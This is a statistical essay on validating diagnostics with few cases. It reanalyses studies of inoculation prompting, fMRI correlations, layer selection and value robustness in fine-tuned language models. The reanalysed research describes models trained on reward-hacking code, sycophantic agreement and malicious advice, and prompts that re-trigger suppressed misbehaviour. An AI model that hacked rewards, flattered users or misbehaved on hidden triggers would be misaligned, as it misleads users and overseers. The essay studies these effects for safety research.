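Suppose that out of 100 proposed diagnostics, ten have a true correlation of 0.8 and ninety have a true correlation of 0.1. If researchers test each on five datasets, about four of the strong diagnostics and five of the weak ones will reach significance. All nine will have an observed correlation of at least 0.88 in absolute value, so the results won't distinguish the strong from the weak. With 50 datasets each, all ten strong diagnostics would reach significance, mostly with observed correlations between 0.67 and 0.88, while the weak ones would hardly ever exceed 0.4. Some weak diagnostics would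 still reach significance with the larger sample, as Friston feared, but their observed correlations would show that they were weak.

Yarkoni makes the same point with confidence intervals. A correlation of 0.75 among 16 people is significant at the 0.001 level, but its 99.9% interval runs from 0.06 to 0.95.

Chance correlations are also larger in small samples. In simulations reported in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019), false positives had correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.75 with 15 cases and 0.2 to 0.25 with 100. In Retraction Watch's interview *Why traditional statistics are often “counterproductive to research the human sciences”* (2017), Andrew Gelman calls it a fallacy to treat a statistically significant result as stronger evidence because it was found despite noisy data. He says that a significant result from a noisy study is more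 likely to be an overestimate and can have the wrong sign.

Gelman and Eric Loken also argued that measurement error can inflate estimates when researchers select for significance. Schimmack and Carlsson, in *Random measurement error and the replication crisis*, reply that measurement error lowers estimates even after selection. The disagreement matters little for a study with five cases, because a correlation must exceed 0.88 to be significant, however noisy the outcomes are. Schimmack and Carlsson agree that nobody should treat an effect size from a small sample as accurate.

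### The dispute over brain scans and personality

Neuroscientists argued at length about this kind of selection in 2009. Functional MRI measures activity in tens of thousands of small cubes of brain, called voxels. Studies of emotion and personality were reporting correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and questionnaire scores. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, thought these were too high to believe. Such questionnaires rarely have a reliability above 0.8, and voxel measurements rarely above 0.7, so even a perfect relation should give a correlation of about √(0.8 × 0.7) = 0.74.

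Vul and colleagues asked how the correlations in 55 articles had been computed, and got answers for 53. In 28 of the studies, the researchers had correlated every voxel with the questionnaire, kept the voxels that correlated best, and reported the correlation for those voxels from the same data. Vul and colleagues simulated this procedure on pure noise, with 10 people and 10,000 voxels, and got high correlations and convincing scatter plots. They also searched 3,315 stocks over ten trading days and found some whose prices had a correlation of −0.87 with the temperature at a weather station in Alaska.

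The replies were sharp, but few defended the reported r values. Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009), in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, argued that searching the whole brain is a valid one-step way to find regions with a reliable correlation, and that the r values only described regions that had already passed a test. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”*, called the criticism overstated because their field already knew that it had to correct for multiple tests. Lazar (2009), in *Discussion of “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”*, described the problem as ordinary selection bias, which is neither new nor specific to brain scans.

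In *Reply to comments on “Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies”* (2009), Vul and colleagues accepted that a properly corrected search can show that a correlation is not zero. They also withdrew the suggestion that correlations above 0.74 were impossible, since 0.74 limits only what one should expect on average. But they did not accept that researchers had treated the r values only as descriptions, citing an article that claimed brain activity explained 74% of the variance in a trait, compared with 16% for a questionnaire. The only reanalysis they knew of used separate data to choose the voxels and to measure the correlation, and r fell from about 0.81 to about 0.56.

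Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were inflated but mostly blamed the small samples. With a true correlation of 0.4, 20 people and a threshold of p < 0.005, a study has a 13% chance of finding a significant correlation, and the studies that find one report 0.69 on average. This inflation occurs even if the researchers choose the brain region in advance. He cited a study of 14 people that found correlations between −0.63 and −0.84, and a follow-up with 53 people that found −0.28.

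The survey data support both explanations. Of the 78 correlations above 0.74, 66 came from studies that had chosen voxels by their correlation. But smaller studies reported larger correlations whether or not they had chosen voxels that way. A team that validates a diagnostic on five datasets and picks the best layer has both problems, and correcting how it picks the layer would not make up for the small sample.

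The earliest warning Vul and colleagues knew of came from psychological testing. In 1950 Edward Cureton chose test items for their ability to predict a random outcome, then measured the test's validity on the same data. The validity was high, but he dismissed it as "Baloney!"

### Choosing a layer by its correlation

A similar choice affects *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, the study of prompts that bring a suppressed behaviour back. The researchers fine-tuned two Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, on five datasets of bad advice, putting an instruction to be malicious before every training example. They scored each prompt by the similarity between the model's internal state just before it answers and its average state on the training examples.

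The researchers compute this score on models they have already fine-tuned, so it is not a diagnostic in the sense used here. A developer can't use it to decide which dataset to avoid, though it might help someone search a finished model for prompts that trigger hidden misbehaviour.

The score has a different value at each layer, and the researchers used the layer with the highest observed rank correlation. At that layer, the average ρ across the five datasets was 0.89 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. Comparing only the text of the prompts gave correlations of 0.67 and 0.51. In a second experiment, where the suppressed behaviour was writing in capital letters, the score's correlations were 0.90 and 0.92.

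It is unclear whether the researchers chose the layer using the same prompts that produced these figures. According to a caption, they compared layers on a held-out set of prompts, but the appendix lists only one set per behaviour, with 18 prompts for misalignment and 20 for capitals. They measured the similarity and the behaviour on separate questions, which prevents a question's content from affecting both, but the chosen layer could still be one that happens to suit these prompts.

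Suppose the same 18 prompts were used both to choose the layer and to measure the correlation. A ρ of 0.77 over 18 independent points has a p-value of about 0.0002. The Bonferroni correction, a strict way to allow for many tries, multiplies the p-value by the number of tries. The larger model has 48 layers, so the corrected p-value is about 0.01, and the other three results are stronger. However, some of the prompts nearly repeat each other, such as "You give advice." and "You are an advisor." If the 18 prompts gave only as much information as 12 independent ones, the corrected p-value would be about 0.16 for the larger model but would stay below 0.01 for the smaller one.

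Some association is therefore likely, but the correlations may be a little too high. The advantage over the text comparison is less certain, because the researchers could choose among 28 or 48 layers for the similarity score but had only one version of the text comparison. A second similarity score showed a similar pattern at the layers chosen for the first, which is somewhat reassuring.

### Remedies

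The simplest remedy is to fix the choices in advance. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends registering the prompts, the settings and the full list of tests that the correction will cover. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) argues that ordinary registration does little to prevent p-hacking when a researcher can query a released model and revise the analysis repeatedly, and proposes registering the analysis for the next model instead. This problem is easier to avoid when validating a diagnostic, because the outcomes don't exist until somebody trains the models. A team can publish its scores, layer and analysis before the first training run.

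A team that doesn't know which layer to use can choose it on separate cases. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chooses the layer for its detectors on training data, so the choice can't bias the evaluation. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured the effect of choosing the layer on the test data instead, using models trained on recordings of the brain's electrical activity. This raised the best layer's result by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case, on scales with a maximum of 1. In 9 of 36 comparisons, it reversed the conclusion about whether the best layer beat the model's last layer.

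The bias can also differ between models. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) points out that larger models have more layers to choose from, so taking the best layer could by itself make them look better. The researchers therefore chose each model's layer using data from some of their human subjects and tested it on the rest. Five datasets are too few to split this way, so a team would have to choose its layer using datasets from an earlier project.

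If the same cases must serve for both, a permutation test can include the selection:

1. Compute the correlation at every layer and keep the strongest.
2. Shuffle the outcomes among the cases, compute the correlation at every layer again, and keep the strongest.
3. Repeat this for all possible shuffles, or for a few thousand random ones.
4. Take as the p-value the share of shuffles whose strongest correlation is at least as strong as the real one.

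In the example with two layers, layer 16 gives a ρ of 0.90, and layer 17, which swaps B and C, ranks the five rates perfectly. A test of layer 17 alone gives p = 2/120, or 0.017. When each shuffle can also use its better layer, four of the 120 reach a correlation as strong, so p is 0.033. This method automatically accounts for the similarity between layers because every shuffle uses the same layers.

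*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) applied this test to a search through 1,024 attention heads, which are small components inside a language model's layers. The study compared how similar a model's internal states are for different demographic groups with how similarly those groups answer surveys. In the shuffled data, the best head's ρ exceeded a threshold of about 0.34 to 0.46, depending on the type of group, only 5% of the time. In the real data, the best head's ρ exceeded the threshold for all six types.

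Robbani also chose heads on half of the groups and scored them on the other half, and separately did the same with prompt templates. For groups defined by age and party, ρ fell from 0.74 to about 0.6. For groups defined by race and religion, it fell from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32, and the best head changed from one split to the next. A permutation test that includes the selection can therefore confirm that a relation exists, but the selected maximum still overestimates its strength.

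Researchers should report every diagnostic they tried, including the ones they abandoned. For layers, a plot of the whole curve is enough. *Hidden APIs in Language Models* (2026) chose layer 19 on validation data and shows that results were high from about layer 16 to layer 23. High results across a range of layers are more convincing than a spike at one layer. Readers who know the number of tries can also correct for it themselves. After 20 tries, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0025, and a correlation across five datasets would need an r of at least 0.98 to reach it. Even for a perfect ranking of five datasets, the corrected p-value is below 0.05 after two tries but not after three.

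## Checking published small-sample claims

Inoculation prompting lets developers train a model on flawed data while limiting how much of the flaw it learns. They add an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to every training prompt, then leave it out when people use the model. Wichers and colleagues proposed choosing the instruction that most strongly brings out the unwanted behaviour before training. Their evidence is a set of correlations over 9 to 21 prompts. They list every prompt in their plots, so a reader can count the cases and work through the other checks.

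In one experiment, Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned a model on programming problems whose solutions were all reward hacks. Each solution returned the exact value that the visible test expected, so it would fail on other inputs. Fine-tuning on such solutions normally teaches a model to hack. When the training prompts asked for code that passes only the given test, the fine-tuned model hacked less on ordinary prompts and solved more problems correctly. They think this works because a model that already hacks on request has little to learn about hacking from these examples, so training pushes it less toward hacking by default.

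### Why a stronger prompt might work better

Wichers and colleagues also sketch a mathematical reason for the rule. Let $T_s$ be the rate of unwanted behaviour when the untrained model receives instruction $s$. Fine-tuning on the flawed data with that instruction raises the rate to $T^*$, which depends on the data but not on the instruction. Only a share $k$ of the increase carries over to ordinary prompts, so

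$$\text{increase on ordinary prompts} = k\,(T^* - T_s).$$

Suppose every training answer is a hack, so $T^*$ is 100%, and $k$ is 0.5. An instruction that makes the untrained model hack 20% of the time leads to a 40-percentage-point increase in hacking on ordinary prompts. One that makes it hack 90% of the time leads to an increase of only 5 percentage points. If $k$ were the same for every instruction, the plotted results would lie on a straight line and the diagnostic would be perfect. In practice, $k$ probably varies with the wording, which scatters the results around the line.

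### The five settings

To test the rule, they measured how much unwanted behaviour each prompt drew from the untrained model. They then fine-tuned models with each prompt and tested them without it. Besides reward hacking, they used three other kinds of flawed data:

- Restaurant reviews in which every review that mentioned ambiance was positive. The model could learn this false cue, which the test data reversed.
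- Arithmetic problems to which the user proposed an answer that was always right. The model could learn to agree with any answer.
- Persuasive but toxic Reddit replies.

| Setting | Model | Score before training | Outcome after training | Runs per prompt | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Mixtral Instruct | Rate of hacks | Rate of correct solutions | apparently 1 | 0.57 |
| False cue | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Accuracy lost when the cue is reversed | Accuracy with the cue reversed | at least 10 | 0.90 |
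| Sycophancy | Gemma 2B Instruct | Agreement with wrong answers | 1 minus that agreement | at least 5 | 0.57 |
| Toxic replies | Qwen 2 7B base | Harassment score | 1 minus the harassment score | 5 | 0.69 |

In a fifth setting, reward hacking with Qwen 2 7B base, the rule failed. None of the four inoculation prompts drew any hacks from the untrained model, so they all scored zero and there was nothing to correlate. All four still beat the baseline, which only added a safety instruction at test time, and two produced models that did better than the untrained one. A developer following the rule could not have used it to choose among the four, and might have rejected them all.

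Wichers and colleagues attribute the failure to the base model's lack of instruction training, which they say left it unable to follow the prompts. Lack of instruction training can't always make the rule fail, because the correlation of 0.69 for toxic replies came from the same model.

### Counting the prompts

The rule is meant to help someone with a given model and dataset choose a prompt, so each prompt counts as one case. The table gives Fisher's interval for each correlation. The last two columns show how wide the interval would be without the neutral and unrelated prompts, such as "Answer in English", if r stayed the same.

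| Setting | r | All prompts | 95% interval | Inoculation prompts | Interval at the same r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 0.57 | 10 | −0.09 to 0.88 | 4 | −0.86 to 0.99 |
| False cue | 0.90 | 9 | 0.59 to 0.98 | 6 | 0.33 to 0.99 |
| Sycophancy | 0.57 | 21 | 0.18 to 0.80 | 16 | 0.10 to 0.83 |
| Toxic replies | 0.69 | 9 | 0.05 to 0.93 | 5 | −0.49 to 0.98 |

One figure caption gives the reward-hacking correlation as 0.60 instead of 0.57. The difference hardly matters, because the interval for 0.60 is −0.05 to 0.89, which still includes zero.

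A developer may find a correlation easier to interpret as the probability that the diagnostic puts two randomly chosen prompts in the right order. If the data are normal, a correlation of r gives a probability of $\frac{1}{2} + \arcsin(r)/\pi$. This is 69% for r = 0.57. At the ends of the interval, it is 47%, slightly worse than chance, and 84%.

The 21 sycophancy prompts probably count as fewer than 21 independent cases. At least six pairs are near-duplicates, such as "Behave as if the above solution is correct" with and without "Special instruction" in front. Counting each pair once leaves 15 cases and an interval of 0.08 to 0.84. But similarly worded prompts can give different results. Changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" made that prompt much less effective, so the right count is between 15 and 21.

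### Choosing among inoculation prompts

Of the 49 points in the four plots, 18 are neutral or unrelated prompts. Wichers and colleagues included them as controls, and they help show that the content of the instruction matters. But a developer who has decided to use inoculation prompting will never pick a prompt like "Answer in English", because they already know to ask for the unwanted behaviour and need help with the wording.

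The controls can raise the correlation through the two-cluster effect, since a prompt that doesn't ask for the behaviour will usually neither elicit it nor inoculate against it. With six controls and four inoculation prompts, clusters 2.35 standard deviations apart on both axes would produce r = 0.57 even if the score were useless within each cluster. The clusters would have to be 6.4 standard deviations apart to produce the 0.90 for the false cue, so the rule probably ranks some of the inoculation prompts correctly in that setting.

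The exceptions that Wichers and colleagues describe are all among the inoculation prompts. One of the only four inoculation prompts in the Mixtral plot contained an example of a hack instead of a request for one. It drew no hacks from the untrained model but still worked well. In the sycophancy setting, three instructions drew a lot of agreement with wrong answers but didn't inoculate well. Most of the seven prompts that asked for praise left sycophancy unchanged or increased it. They did reduce how much the model praised users, so they seem to have inoculated against what they literally asked for.

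The toxic replies fit the rule better. Asking for a "very mean and disrespectful" reply worked better than asking for a "harassing" one. But the outcomes for all nine prompts lie between roughly 0.87 and 0.91, so even choosing the best prompt would have changed the harassment score by only a few hundredths.

One could defend the rule as a way to filter prompts instead of ranking them, since it would save training runs, though it would also discard some good prompts. In the sycophancy setting, every instruction that drew no more agreement than the baseline failed, so a developer could have rejected those without training on them. But the same filter would have rejected Mixtral's example of a hack and all four prompts for Qwen.

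### Seeds and other choices

Wichers and colleagues averaged most outcomes over at least five training runs, but the Mixtral plot seems to be the exception, since its error bars reflect only the choice of test problems. Seed noise would tend to lower the correlation, so the true value for Mixtral could be higher than 0.57. But the rates of correct solutions ranged from about 0.1 to 0.6, so a seed effect of a few percentage points would make little difference.

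The toxic replies are more sensitive to noise, even though each outcome is averaged over five runs. The outcomes have a standard deviation of perhaps 0.01 across prompts. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 remained in the five-run averages, their reliability would be 0.75, and we would expect a perfect diagnostic to reach a correlation of only 0.87.

The correlations include every inoculation prompt that Wichers and colleagues tried, so there is little sign that they selected among the prompts. Their choice of outcome is more open to question. For sycophancy and toxicity they used the unwanted behaviour itself, but for reward hacking they used the rate of correct solutions. A prompt can raise that rate by helping the model learn to program, even if it has no effect on hacking. They could just as well have used the rate of hacks, which might have given a different correlation.

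### Pooling the four settings

The best argument for the rule is that it gave a positive correlation in all four settings where it could be tested, with four models and four kinds of behaviour. The agreement in sign is weak evidence by itself, since four coin tosses give the same result one time in eight. Pooling also uses the size of each correlation and the number of prompts behind it:

1. Convert each r to Fisher's z. In the order of the table, this gives 0.648, 1.472, 0.648 and 0.848.
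2. Weight each z by n − 3, which gives weights of 7, 6, 18 and 6, or 37 in total.
3. Take the weighted mean, 30.11/37 = 0.814. Its standard error is $1/\sqrt{37} = 0.164$.
4. Convert the mean and its limits back to correlations. The result is 0.67, with an interval of 0.46 to 0.81.

This is much better evidence than any one of the plots with r below 0.7. It rules out a weak correlation as well as zero. But the calculation assumes that the true correlation is the same in every setting and that the prompts are independent.

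The standard check on the first assumption adds up the weighted squared differences between each z and the mean. Here the sum is 3.3, close to the expected value of about 3 if all four settings had the same correlation (p = 0.35). The data are therefore compatible with a single correlation, but with four small studies the check could easily miss large differences.

A developer usually wants to apply the rule to a new model and a new behaviour. For that purpose, each setting counts as one case, so n is 4. The unweighted average of the four z values is 0.904, with a standard error of 0.195. Because four values give a poor estimate of their spread, the standard error is multiplied by 3.18 instead of 1.96, and the interval for the average correlation is 0.28 to 0.91. The prediction interval for the correlation in any one new setting is wider, from −0.45 to 0.98.

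These figures also leave out the fifth setting, where the rule failed completely. Its correlation is undefined, but counting it as zero is more honest than ignoring it. Doing so lowers the average correlation from 0.72 to 0.62 and changes its interval to 0.07 to 0.88. Some positive average association still seems likely.

Pooling the correlations doesn't remove the influence of the controls, because all four plots include them. If the correlations stayed the same without the controls, the first method would give an interval of 0.34 to 0.85. But about two thirds of the weight would come from the sycophancy setting, where several inoculation prompts didn't follow the rule. There is fairly good evidence that prompts which elicit the behaviour work better than those which don't, but much less that the rule can pick the best of several inoculation prompts. Wichers and colleagues warn that the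 noisy correlation may make that choice difficult.

### Later use of the rule

Other researchers have already used the rule. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replaced the instruction with an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained to produce the unwanted trait, which they attached during fine-tuning and removed afterwards. To compare the adapter with a good inoculation prompt, they wrote ten rephrasings of "You are a malicious, evil assistant" and kept the one that elicited the most emergent misalignment, "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor."

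Riché and colleagues applied the rule but didn't test it, because they didn't fine-tune models with the nine rejected rephrasings. Similarly, Deng and colleagues trained only on the problem orders that looked best in SimHack. Riché and colleagues also didn't rely on the rule for their final choice. In each of their four setups with emergent misalignment, they fine-tuned with the original prompt, the selected rephrasing and a task-specific prompt, then reported whichever gave the best result.

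They provide more direct evidence about prompts that elicit very little. In three of their setups, prompts could not bring out the unwanted trait:

- Answering in a letter cipher that the model had not yet learned.
- Hate speech, which the model's safety training led it to refuse.
- Sycophancy in a base model that followed instructions unreliably.

Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods in these setups. It did not stop the model from learning the cipher or the hate speech, while the adapters worked in all three setups. This fits the rule, but there are only three cases, and they differ in model, trait and dataset. The base-model setup also contrasts with the Qwen result of Wichers and colleagues, where prompts that elicited nothing still worked. A low score is therefore reason to doubt a prompt, but it does not prove that the prompt will fail.

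### Different prompts in training and testing

A more basic objection is that a low rate of misbehaviour on ordinary prompts could partly reflect the change of prompt between training and testing. Inoculation prompting always tests a model with a different prompt from the one used in training, so the model might have learned the unwanted behaviour but show it only when a prompt resembles the training prompt. Riché and colleagues describe the argument that a fixed training prompt can make any trait depend on the prompt in this way, including a trait that the prompt doesn't mention or one that the developers want to keep.

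In the equation above, a prompt can limit the increase on ordinary prompts through a high $T_s$, which is the reason behind the rule, or through a low $k$, which means that what the model learns stays tied to the training prompt. The Qwen prompts had a $T_s$ of zero, so on this theory they can only have worked through a low $k$. Strongly worded prompts may be more distinctive, which could lower $k$ as well as raise $T_s$. The score would then correlate with the outcome even if the model had learned to misbehave only when given the training prompt.

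There is good evidence that this happens to some extent. Riché and colleagues gave inoculated models prompts that should be harmless, such as "You are not a malicious, evil assistant." In three setups, the unwanted trait returned when prompts negated the training prompt, copied its structure or shared its keywords. The adapters left far fewer such triggers. Riché and colleagues picked these setups because inoculation prompting creates triggers there, so the results don't show how common the problem is.

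The change of prompt can't explain everything, though. Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions worked much worse than inoculation prompts, even though they also make the training prompt differ from the test prompt. In the toxic-replies setting, the inoculated model was less harassing even when the test prompt asked for a mean reply. But in the sycophancy setting, the inoculated model misbehaved on request about as much as a model trained without inoculation. It may have kept the behaviour and shown it when prompted, or it may just have followed the instruction.

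The correlations behind the selection rule therefore apply only to behaviour on the test prompts. A high-scoring prompt might look best on an ordinary question but leave more hidden triggers than a milder one. The ranking could also depend on how long training lasts. In preliminary experiments on reward hacking and toxic replies, Wichers and colleagues found signs that inoculation becomes less effective with more training steps.

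### A correlation of −0.41 over nine data mixtures

The second published case is also an attempt to predict a property of fine-tuned models from an earlier measurement. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch on nine mixtures of web text, code and reference works, at sizes of 240 million and one billion parameters. They then fine-tuned every model on the same instruction dataset. They tested the models on 20 benchmarks before and after fine-tuning to see which early results predict later ones.

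In this study, "alignment" means agreement between a model's accuracy and its confidence, not anything about its values or behaviour. Confidence is the average probability that the model gives to the answers it chooses. For each model, Fan and colleagues correlate accuracy and confidence across the benchmarks in a category. The correlation is high if the model is more confident on the benchmarks where it is more accurate. It doesn't detect overconfidence that is the same on every benchmark, so a model with accuracies of 40, 50 and 60% and confidences of 80, 90 and 100% would have a perfect score of 1.

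They then correlated this alignment score before fine-tuning with the score afterwards, across the nine mixtures:

| Model size | Commonsense | Science | Language inference | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 million | 0.73 | 0.62 | −0.41 | 0.50 |
| 1 billion | 0.54 | 0.31 | −0.40 | 0.27 |

Language inference means judging whether one sentence follows from another. Fan and colleagues take its negative values to mean that fine-tuning reverses the earlier pattern, so mixtures with good alignment before fine-tuning tend to have poor alignment afterward.

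With nine cases, Fisher's interval for r = −0.41 is −0.84 to 0.35, and the p-value is 0.27. The true correlation could be strongly negative, zero or moderately positive. The nearly identical value for the larger model comes from the same nine mixtures, so it is not an independent replication. Even if the two results were independent, the pooled interval would be −0.76 to 0.14, which still includes zero.

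The nine mixtures aren't independent either, because they combine three web sources with three sets of proportions, and mixtures with the same source share much of their data. Across the three web sources, the published alignment scores give a correlation of about 0.00 for the smaller model and −0.99 for the larger. Three points are too few to rely on either correlation, but the difference between the two shows how unstable the pattern is.

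The alignment scores are also noisy, because each is itself a correlation over a few benchmarks. Language inference has only four benchmarks, and one of them, CommitmentBank, contains 56 questions, so an accuracy of 50% on it has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points.

The word "reverses" could also mislead readers about the level of alignment, which rose for all three web sources in the larger model. Their scores were −0.26, −0.10 and 0.01 before fine-tuning and 0.66, 0.42 and 0.32 afterwards, so their order reversed while alignment improved.

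There is some support for the weaker claim that alignment persists less for language inference than for commonsense questions. For the smaller model, the difference between −0.41 and 0.73 has a p-value of about 0.02, but correcting for the six possible pairs of categories raises it to 0.11.

Another result in the study has a far smaller p-value. Fan and colleagues correlated the models' confidence on every pair of benchmarks, before and after fine-tuning, and found that the two sets of correlations resembled each other (r = 0.73, p < 10⁻³²). Twenty benchmarks form 190 pairs, and a correlation of 0.73 would give this p-value if the pairs were independent. But all 190 values come from the same nine mixtures, so although the similarity may well be real, the p-value greatly overstates the evidence that it would appear with other mixtures.

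Nine cases are enough to support some of the study's other conclusions. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning, correlates at 0.99 before and after fine-tuning for both model sizes, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.95 to 1.00. Across all benchmarks and both sizes, 18 of the 40 accuracy correlations are significant at the 0.05 level, and all 18 are positive.

The evidence that particular benchmarks are unreliable is mixed. For WiC, which tests the meaning of words in context, the correlations are −0.07 and −0.43. Pooling them gives an interval of −0.68 to 0.29, so WiC is probably not a good early predictor. For MNLI, a language-inference benchmark, the correlation is −0.34 in the smaller model and 0.53 in the larger. Fan and colleagues read this as an improvement with size, but the difference has a p-value of 0.10, and the pooled interval is −0.42 to 0.59. We can't tell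 from these data whether MNLI is a poor predictor or whether how well it predicts depends on model size.

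## Designing a stronger validation

The nine data mixtures of Fan and colleagues were too few to show whether MNLI is a poor predictor, and no reanalysis can change that. A team that hasn't started training can still choose a better design. The steps, in order, are:

1. State the decision that the diagnostic will inform.
2. Define the population of cases that the decision covers.
3. Sample cases across the diagnostic's range.
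4. Choose the number of cases and seeds.
5. Fix the score, the outcome and the analysis in writing.
6. Hold out cases that play no part in building the diagnostic.
7. Compare the diagnostic with simple baselines.
8. Score its forecasts on the held-out cases.

### From a decision to a list of cases

Suppose the team in the running example wants to reject any dataset that would push its chat model's misalignment rate above 5%. The cases then have to be datasets, the outcome has to be a rate rather than a rank, and the claim concerns one model. The population is the datasets the team might buy. Datasets written to be harmful are easier to get, but they fall outside this population, as do harmless trivia questions.

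The team should then list the datasets in that population and note where each came from. If one publisher supplies half of them, taking one or two from that publisher is better than taking ten.

Picking datasets at random from the list would give many with middling scores and few with high or low ones. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem when they selected their 64 sets of six values. They drew 100,000 random sets and calculated the coherence of each, meaning the average similarity between the model's internal representations of the values in it. They then divided nearly the whole range of coherence into four bins of equal width and took 16 sets from each. This gave them many very coherent and very incoherent sets, but also enough from the middle that the plot doesn't just show two clusters.

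This kind of sampling makes a trend easier to detect, but it also raises the correlation. If coherence is roughly normal among random sets, the four bins make its standard deviation about 1.5 times as large. The study's correlation of 0.43 between coherence and robustness would then be about 0.30 among random sets. Reliably detecting a correlation of 0.43 takes about 40 cases, and detecting one of 0.30 takes about 84, so the sampling roughly halved the training needed. But 0.30 is the better estimate for a developer whose candidate sets resemble random ones.

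### How many cases

Fisher's method gives the number of cases if the team first says what it wants to rule out. To get a lower confidence limit above some minimum, convert both the expected correlation and the minimum to Fisher's z and calculate

$$n = 3 + \left(\frac{1.96}{z_{\text{expected}} - z_{\text{minimum}}}\right)^2.$$

For an observed correlation of 0.9 and a minimum of 0.7, the z values are 1.472 and 0.867. This gives n = 13.5, so the validation needs 14 cases.

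A team may instead want a good chance of detecting a correlation at all. The probability of reaching p < 0.05 when the correlation is real is the study's power, and researchers often aim for 80%. The formula is then

$$n = 3 + \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{z_{\text{true}}}\right)^2,$$

where 0.84 is the value that a standard normal variable stays below 80% of the time.

| Aim | Cases needed |
|---|---|
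| Observed r of 0.9, lower limit above 0.7 | 14 |
| Observed r of 0.9, lower limit above 0.8 | 31 |
| Observed r of 0.6, lower limit above 0.3 | 30 |
| 80% power if the true r is 0.7 | 14 |
| 80% power if the true r is 0.5 | about 29 |
| 80% power if the true r is 0.3 | 85 |

These numbers are for independent cases, so a study that uses several versions of the same dataset needs more cases. The "true r" is the correlation with noisy outcomes, which is lower than the correlation with each dataset's average outcome over all seeds. A team that expects a very good diagnostic but trains with only one seed per dataset should therefore plan for a moderate correlation.

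### More cases or more seeds

Suppose the team can do 30 training runs. It could train once on each of 30 datasets, six times on each of five, or something in between. To compare these designs, assume that the diagnostic's true correlation is 0.8 and that, as in the running example, the standard deviation across seeds is 3 points and the variance between datasets is 4.3.

With one seed per dataset, the reliability is again 0.32, so the expected correlation is 0.8 × √0.32 = 0.45. Its Fisher z is 0.49. With 30 cases, the standard error is 1/√27 = 0.19, so the expected z is about 2.6 standard errors above zero. The results for the other designs are as follows.

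| Datasets | Seeds per dataset | Expected r | Expected z divided by its standard error | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 0.45 | 2.6 | 72% |
| 15 | 2 | 0.56 | 2.2 | 59% |
| 10 | 3 | 0.61 | 1.9 | 47% |
| 5 | 6 | 0.69 | 1.2 | 22% |

The design with five datasets has the highest expected correlation but gives the weakest evidence. Extra seeds make each point more accurate, but they don't reduce the chance that the few datasets chosen happen to show a correlation. Adding datasets does, and in this example that matters more, even though results vary a lot between seeds.

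The team still needs some repeated seeds, because with one run per dataset it can't tell seed noise from real differences between datasets. A reasonable compromise is 24 datasets with a second model trained on six of them, which also takes 30 runs. The expected z is then still about 2.4 standard errors above zero. If the six pairs gave a seed standard deviation of 3 points, its 95% interval would be 1.9 to 6.6 points, which is rough but enough to show whether noise is a serious problem.

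Repeats also reveal failures that happen with only some seeds. A dataset that leads to a 10% misalignment rate in every run has the same average as one that leads to 50% in a fifth of runs and 0% in the rest, but a developer would probably treat them differently. The repeated datasets should include some with high scores, where seed-dependent failures matter most.

The calculation assumes that a run on a new dataset takes no more work than another run on an old one. If each new dataset takes weeks to collect, fewer datasets with two or three seeds each may be better.

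### The study of 64 value sets

Liu and colleagues used nearly all their runs on separate cases. They trained a copy of Qwen-3-8B on each of the 64 sets, using 2,000 pairs of better and worse answers for each value. They measured how firmly each model held to its values under pressure. First, they gave it 300 scenarios in which a value from its set conflicted with one from outside it. They then repeated each scenario, but inserted a reply that violated the trained value, as if the model had written it, followed by a user message saying "Tell me more". A robust model returns to its trained value instead of continuing in the direction of the inserted reply.

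The rank correlation between coherence and robustness was 0.43 (p = 0.0005, 95% interval 0.20 to 0.62). Some association is therefore very likely for this model, but the interval excludes a nearly perfect one.

Small studies of the same effect could give very different correlations. If the true correlation is 0.43 and a team draws six sets at random from this population, 95% of such studies would give correlations between roughly −0.6 and 0.9, calculated with Fisher's method. About a fifth would give a negative correlation. Depending on which sets it drew, a team could get 0.9 and think it had an excellent diagnostic, or get −0.2 and probably drop the idea.

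The choice of outcome doesn't seem to have inflated the result. With two other measures of robustness, adapted from earlier papers, the correlations were 0.58 and 0.62, both higher than with the measure in the main analysis. The 64 sets all draw on the same 49 values, and two random sets share 0.7 values on average, which probably makes the interval slightly too narrow.

The comparison with a baseline is less clear. When Liu and colleagues calculated coherence from the written descriptions of the values instead of the model's activations, the correlation was only 0.12 and not significant, compared with 0.43 for the activation-based score. But they had chosen the sets to spread out the activation-based score, which gave it an advantage. If we treat the two correlations as if they came from separate samples, the difference between them has a p-value of about 0.07. A fairer comparison would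 use sets that vary widely on both scores.

An earlier part of the study asks how training on one value affects others. For example, does training a model to give honest feedback on creative work also make it more willing to disagree with experts? They trained a separate model on each of 49 values and tested it on 66. If the model acted on a value in a share $a$ of the tests before training and $a'$ afterwards, the effect is

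$$G = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a' - a}{1 - a} & \text{if } a' \ge a,\\[2ex] \dfrac{a' - a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a. \end{cases}$$

A rise from 60% to 80% gives 0.5, because training closed half of the remaining gap. A fall from 60% to 30% gives −0.5.

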